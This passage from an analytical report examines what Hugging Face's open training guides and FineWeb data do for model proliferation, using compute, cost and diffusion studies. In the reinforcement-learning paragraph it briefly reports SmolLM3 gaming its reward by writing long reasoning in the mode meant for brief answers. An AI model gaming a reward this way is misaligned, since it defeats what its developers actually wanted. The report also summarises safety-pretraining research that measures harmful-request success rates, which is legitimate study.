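At SemiAnalysis's October 2025 price of $1.70, the total would be about $744,000. Neither figure includes salaries or the later training that turned SmolLM3 into an assistant. A newcomer might also have trouble renting GPUs for only the weeks it needs. In early 2026 short-term capacity had sold out, and half the providers that SemiAnalysis asked had no 64-GPU clusters available. A one-year contract for 384 GPUs at $2.35 would cost about $7.9 million, though it would provide enough time for seven such projects.

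The sources differ on some details, but not in ways that change the overall account of the training. The announcement gives 24 days for the main run, presumably excluding downtime. Another part of the playbook lists 20 days instead of 15 for the first set of ablations, which would add 23,040 GPU-hours.

Ablations and debugging took 161,280 GPU-hours, or 37% of the total. A reader who copied SmolLM3 exactly could save at most roughly that much compute, worth about $380,000 at the March 2026 price. A reader who wants a different model would save less, because they would need to repeat many of the tests. But an inexperienced team working without the guide might have wasted far more than Hugging Face did, and the table can't show how much.

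### How far SmolLM3 is from the frontier

SmolLM3's pretraining took about 2 × 10²³ operations. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, took about 3.2 × 10²³ in 2020. SmolLM3 used less compute than a frontier model from five years earlier, although better data and methods now produce more capable models from the same compute.

Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations in 2024, or 190 times as many as SmolLM3. The largest training run that the research institute Epoch AI has estimated is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶, or 2,500 times as many as SmolLM3. Newer models may have used more. When Hugging Face worked out how many GPUs it needed, it assumed that each would perform 216 trillion useful operations per second. At that speed, its 384 GPUs would need more than 14 years to train Llama 3.1 405B and about 190 years to train Grok 4.

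The problems also change with scale. Hugging Face notes that small models rarely have sudden jumps in error, while larger ones need protection against them. After the restart, SmolLM3's training was fairly uneventful apart from server failures, so the run offers little experience of instability in large models. It also offers no experience of training mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, because SmolLM3 uses all its parameters for every token.

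### Two or three people

Hugging Face estimates that two or three people with enough compute could pretrain a model like Llama 3. This is a judgement from experience, and the playbook describes no test of it. The estimate covers only the main pretraining work, and Hugging Face would add people for other languages, images and later training. SmolLM3's announcement lists 23 authors, though many presumably worked on data, evaluation or software.

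The "enough compute" condition is hard to meet. Epoch AI puts the training compute for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 at just under 10²⁵ operations, about 50 times SmolLM3's total. Renting the GPUs would cost around $16 million even if they ran at 40% of their theoretical speed, about what Meta achieved with its largest Llama model. That is far more than three salaries, so the estimate supports the proliferation worry mainly for governments and companies that can pay for the cluster.

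The two or three people would also need experience. Hugging Face's team had trained several generations of models, and it relied on that experience to recognise the shuffling bug, reuse an old data loader and compare SmolLM3 with SmolLM2. Hugging Face describes training as learning by doing and argues that teams that train a model every quarter improve much faster than those that train one every year. Reading can replace only part of that practice. But Hugging Face said it would release SmolLM3's logs and intermediate versions, so a newcomer can now make the kind of comparison that exposed the bug.

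The playbook warns that readers may not need to train a model, but it allows three exceptions: a specific research question, a practical need that no existing model can meet, or a gap in what open developers offer. For example, a company might need a model for unusual hardware, or have to prove to a regulator exactly what went into it. For everyone else, Hugging Face points out that training an existing model on another 1 trillion tokens still costs less than training a new one on more than 10 trillion. This advice probably prevents some wasteful projects. It would not deter someone who wants a dangerous model that no developer will release, because the lack of such a model is also a gap in what open developers offer.

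All of this comes from Hugging Face, which ran the project and wants more people to train models. The company chose which failures to describe, and no outsider has published a competing account. The story of the bug is fairly credible because the company is admitting its own mistakes. Its claim about team size deserves more caution, since it supports the company's case for spreading the knowledge.

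### After pretraining

To turn SmolLM3 into an assistant, the team trained it on worked reasoning, then on sample conversations, and finally on pairs of better and worse answers. Stronger models generated much of this material. In many of the pairs, the better answer came from Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with ten times as many parameters as SmolLM3, and the worse one came from a tiny Qwen model.

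Experiments on these stages are much cheaper. The first tests on conversations took 30 to 90 minutes on eight H100s, or less than $30 each at the March 2026 price. Readers can also apply the methods to open-weight models far stronger than SmolLM3. This chapter may therefore matter more to the proliferation worry than the account of pretraining does.

The benchmarks missed another bug. When the team asked the model to play a character such as a pirate, it ignored the request because the team's software had deleted the instructions describing each character from all the training conversations. Fixing this did not change the benchmark scores, so the team might never have noticed the bug without talking to the model.

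The guide covers reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces whatever earns a reward, in less detail. The team skipped this stage for SmolLM3, mostly for lack of time, and tried it after the release. SmolLM3 can answer briefly or after long reasoning, and the team used mathematics problems to improve the brief answers. The model earned higher rewards, but it did so by writing long reasoning in the mode meant for brief answers. When the team penalised answers longer than about 2,500 to 3,000 tokens, the length stayed under control and the model's score on a competition mathematics exam still nearly doubled. Attempts to train both modes together remained unstable.

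Those experiments were very different from frontier practice. Hugging Face recommends reinforcement learning mainly for models with more than 20 billion parameters, but its own tests used a 3-billion-parameter model and centred on mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. The SmolLM3 team also copied answers from a stronger model, which a developer at the frontier cannot do. Hugging Face acknowledges that such a developer may have to start with reinforcement learning, and adds that people in that position "probably aren't reading this anyway".

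## Studies of how training know-how spreads and what it is worth

The guides' effect on who can build powerful AI depends on what other developers do with them. Technical reports show which developers have used the FineWeb data and methods. Case studies and statistics from other models give a rough idea of how much know-how is worth compared with compute.

### Who builds on FineWeb

One of the largest projects to use FineWeb is Apertus, a pair of Swiss models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe in *Apertus* how two universities and the national supercomputing centre trained the models on 15 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 GPUs. Most of the English web text came from FineWeb-Edu and another selection from FineWeb, and most of the text in other languages came from FineWeb2. Training the larger model took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, 30 times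 as many as SmolLM3 and a sixth as many as Llama 3.1 405B.

The Swiss team also had know-how of its own. Its changes to the architecture and optimizer made its test runs 30 to 40% more efficient, and it built on Nvidia's training software instead of Hugging Face's. Late in training, it switched to less precise 8-bit numbers, which made training 26% faster, but after about 300 billion tokens the error jumped and the team had to switch back.

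In *LLM-jp-4*, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) in Japan used FineWeb and also copied the method behind FineWeb-Edu. They wanted to release their models without restrictions and worried about the licence of Llama 3, which Hugging Face had used to rate pages for educational value. So they had Qwen3-32B rate the same pages using the same instructions, trained a new classifier on its ratings, and ran the classifier on all 24.5 billion documents in FineWeb.

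Other developers use the data more simply. *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes another "sovereign" model, lists FineWeb2 as its source for five European languages. *UltraX* (2026) tests a new way of cleaning text on FineWeb.

Like downloads and citations, such examples show how far the guides have reached but not what difference they made. A download may go unused, and a team that cites FineWeb might have trained much the same model on DCLM or RefinedWeb. LLM-jp-4 gives some indication of the difference, because its team had to do without the finished FineWeb-Edu. Scoring all the documents took about 4,600 GPU-hours (128 GPUs for about a day and a half), which would cost about $11,000 at March 2026 H100 prices. Hugging Face had used about 80,000 GPU-hours on the ablations for FineWeb. The published method therefore probably saved the Japanese team more than the finished subset would have.

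### Safety research from scratch

FineWeb and the SmolLM recipes have also helped safety researchers, who can answer some questions only by training a model from scratch. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model becomes safer if its pretraining text teaches it how to handle harmful material. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, following SmolLM2's published setup, including FineWeb-Edu. They then trained the models further on harmless mathematics problems, which tends to weaken safety training, and counted how often harmful requests succeeded.

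With ordinary pretraining text, 38.8% of the requests succeeded. Keeping only the safest text raised the rate to 43.8%, perhaps because the model had never seen harmful material and had not learned how to respond to it. Adding unsafe pages rewritten with explanations of the harm brought the rate down to 33.6%, adding examples of refusals brought it to 25.1%, and adding moral lessons brought it to 20.0%. It fell to about 8% when the team also marked unsafe passages with a special tag during pretraining and steered the finished model away from text likely to produce that tag. The rate was about 30% when the team introduced the tag only after pretraining, a comparison that can't be made with a downloaded model alone.

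These experiments can take fairly little compute. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) tests a related method on models of the same design, trained on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. Training each model takes about 10²¹ operations, roughly 1/200 of the compute used for SmolLM3.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tests whether a developer can keep a model from learning a subject by filtering out individual tokens during training. The experiments use FineWeb-Edu, which is filtered for educational content, because models trained on ordinary FineWeb did poorly on the relevant biomedical tests, even with 1.8 billion parameters. The educational filter therefore helps other developers train models with biomedical knowledge as well as helping researchers study how to remove it.

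All of these projects used the data or the recipes for small models. Neither Maini and colleagues nor the Swiss team used Hugging Face's software for training on many GPUs, so there is much less evidence that people use the Ultra-Scale Playbook than that they use FineWeb. A publisher worried about misuse could support most of this safety research by releasing data and recipes for small models while withholding advice on very large training runs.

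### How others caught up with GPT-3

Ben Cottier studied the spread of an earlier generation of models, GPT-3 and eight similar ones, in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, written in 2022 for the think tank Rethink Priorities. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months of GPT-3's publication in May 2020. But no one successfully reproduced GPT-3 itself until Meta did so with OPT-175B, 23 months after GPT-3's publication.

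Cottier concluded that access to compute most held back other developers trying to build a model like GPT-3, followed by the difficulty of finding people with the right experience. Data was not a serious obstacle. On average, a project spent an estimated 16 times as much on compute as on salaries. Publicity about what GPT-3 could do helped these developers most, followed by sponsored compute and then open-source tools for large-scale training.

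Rethink Priorities estimated that a team with about $10 million for compute could reproduce GPT-3 with four people who had two years of relevant experience between them, because it could afford mistakes and inefficient training. A team with $2 million would have needed the talent and hardware of the top three to seven laboratories. By these figures, excellent staff and direct access to hardware together reduced the compute spending needed by about a factor of five. A training guide provides only some of what excellent staff know, and it does not provide access to hardware.

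Cottier also estimated that knowing GPT-3's published hyperparameters, the settings that control training, saved a replicator about 8% of its compute, with a plausible range of 1 to 20%. EleutherAI, a collective of mostly part-time volunteers, based a smaller model on those settings and probably finished about two weeks sooner as a result. OpenAI did not publish its training code, but Cottier thought that doing so would have saved EleutherAI about two months and Meta about two weeks.

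The difference between EleutherAI and Meta fits Shevlane and Dafoe's idea of a "Goldilocks zone" of readers who lack the knowledge but are able to use it. DeepMind and Google were above this zone because they already had the engineers, data and compute, and mainly lacked the conviction that such large models were worth building. Cottier was 90% confident that publishing code a year or more after a model appeared would speed up the leading developers' later models by a month at most. These are one researcher's judgements about a handful of projects, but they come closer than download counts to measuring the effect of published know-how.

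More than a year before FineWeb was released, Cottier tentatively recommended that developers avoid openly releasing large new datasets and consider controlled access instead. Cottier reasoned that data, tools and methods help other people build models even when nobody releases the models themselves. The recommendation fits poorly with the finding that data had not held anyone back.

### Compute and know-how in 809 models

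Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, took a statistical approach. They collected the scores of 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Most of the scores came from a leaderboard that Hugging Face ran. They calculated each model's training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens, then fitted the equation

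log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder.

If p is the score as a fraction, its log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)). Ten times as much compute raises the log-odds by 0.79, which would take a model from 50% to about 69%. The period term measures progress that developers share, the developer term measures how much better one company does than others with the same compute, and the remainder covers everything specific to a single model. Dividing a term by 0.79 and raising 10 to that power gives the equivalent multiple of compute. The period term rose by 0.69 between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024, so shared progress had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5.

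Mertens and colleagues then compared the best models of the first and last periods. They also compared the first model from a major developer to score at least 15%, after a correction for guessing, with the smallest such model. The lower rows give each factor's contribution to the change in log-odds.

| | Best model | Smallest model scoring 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Models compared | Llama 2 70B, GPT-4.5 | Flan UL2, Minitron 4B |
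| Score | 30.2% to 84.6% | 16.6% to 18.0% |
| Training compute | 8 × 10²³ to 4 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 × 10²³ to 2.5 × 10²¹ |
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Remainder | −1.3 | 0.0 |

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of frontier performance to compute. Compute at the frontier grew about 5,000-fold, which could by itself account for the whole improvement. The compute needed to reach a fixed score of 15% fell 50-fold, and shared progress and the developers' own methods contributed about equally to that fall. When they included small developers, the fall was close to 8,000-fold.

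Know-how therefore matters more below the frontier. This weakens the acceleration version of the argument against publishing, because a guide can add little to a race that depends mainly on compute. It supports the proliferation version, because better methods let many more developers reach a level that used to require a large cluster. But the guides can explain only part of this effect, since half of the 50-fold fall came from methods specific to each developer, and much of the shared half came from research papers and other open releases.

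Some of the apparent know-how may also be compute that the study did not count. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and retraining what remained, so its compute figure probably leaves out most of the compute used. Microsoft appears 60 times as efficient as small developers, which may similarly be due partly to training on text written by stronger models, and partly to filtering for educational text, as in FineWeb-Edu.

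Conversely, the study counts some know-how as compute. Its compute formula counts operations, regardless of how many GPUs performed them. If a team follows the Ultra-Scale Playbook and gets 50% more training out of the same cluster, the formula attributes the gain to more compute rather than to better methods. The error is small beside a 5,000-fold increase, but it makes the study of little use for estimating the playbook's value.

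The frontier figures also depend on outside estimates of training compute, because companies such as OpenAI do not disclose it. The estimate for GPT-4.5 may well be too high, since it is about eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, the largest run Epoch AI had estimated. If GPT-4.5 had used only as much compute as Grok 4, the contribution of compute would fall from 2.9 to about 2.2, which is still most of the total improvement of 2.5. Mertens and colleagues also repeated their analysis without the models whose compute estimates came from the least certain source, and compute remained the main factor.

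The study relies mainly on one benchmark, although results were similar on a mathematics test, where shared progress was worth 11 times the compute. It leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and have since become standard at the frontier. Its data end in March 2025, a month after the Ultra-Scale Playbook and seven months before the Smol playbook. No published study appears to have isolated the effect of the guides.

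### Who gains when methods spread

More efficient training can improve followers' models without helping them catch up with the leaders. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a developer with a fixed budget gets a better model than before. The richest developers benefit from this too, so they can stay ahead.

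This simple model assumes that all developers get each improvement, but Pilz and colleagues point out that frontier companies increasingly keep their advances secret. A training guide mainly helps other developers, because frontier companies already know most of what is in it. It should therefore produce more of the access effect and less of the performance effect than a new discovery would. This affects safety because the largest developers will probably discover dangerous capabilities first. Governments and companies can use the time before others catch up to test the models and prepare defences, and anything that helps followers shortens that time.

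Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how far copying can make up for a lack of compute in laboratories with about a tenth as much as the leaders. Copying can be quick. For example, academics came close to reproducing DeepMind's protein-folding model AlphaFold 2 within seven months, and several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But rich laboratories also copy from poor ones, and even a company that understood a new method at once would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. Epoch AI doubts that copying methods can close a tenfold gap. It expects more from distillation, which might narrow the gap severalfold. In distillation, a model is trained on a stronger model's answers, as Hugging Face did with SmolLM3.

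If followers could copy what works, they should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of their compute on final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, checked this using financial disclosures from two Chinese companies. Final runs took 22.6% of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Zhipu, now called Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax's share fits this prediction, but Zhipu's is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and the uncertainties are large.

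The figures suggest an upper limit on what copying could save. If MiniMax had needed no experiments or other research, it could have spent about 4.4 times as much on final runs, and Zhipu about 8 times as much. Neither increase would have made up for a tenfold gap in compute. SmolLM3's main run took 63% of the project's GPU time, a much larger share than final runs took at any of the three companies, but that figure covers one model of a familiar design and leaves out Hugging Face's other research.

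### Downloading a model instead of training one

Downloading a capable model is easier than training one from a guide. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed model. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. A newcomer with the playbooks and a million dollars would end up with something like SmolLM3, which is far weaker than the best open-weight models.

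Using a downloaded model is also much cheaper than training one. In 2022 Rethink Priorities estimated that running BLOOM for a day, long enough to generate 150 million words, cost $240 in compute. The guides to pretraining therefore add little for a malicious user while strong open-weight models remain available. This conclusion does not extend to the Smol playbook's advice on later stages of training.

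Training know-how generally helps whoever builds the next open-weight model, as critics can point out, but Hugging Face's guides probably contribute little to the strongest ones. The Ultra-Scale Playbook teaches methods that DeepSeek developed and published, so in that case the knowledge went from a leading open developer to Hugging Face. The guides are more likely to help teams such as those behind Apertus and LLM-jp-4, whose models do not surpass the best one available for download. That could change if the leading open developers stopped releasing their models, and Epoch AI notes that Alibaba has leaned towards closed releases.

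Moonshot's own pressing shortage seems to be chips. Chinese laboratories have used Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them, and the United States restricted this in November 2026. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to these overseas chips. The company has an interest in making the restrictions sound harmful. But if the forecast is roughly right, losing the chips would delay the next strong open-weight model by far more than the few weeks or months that Cottier thought published code could save.
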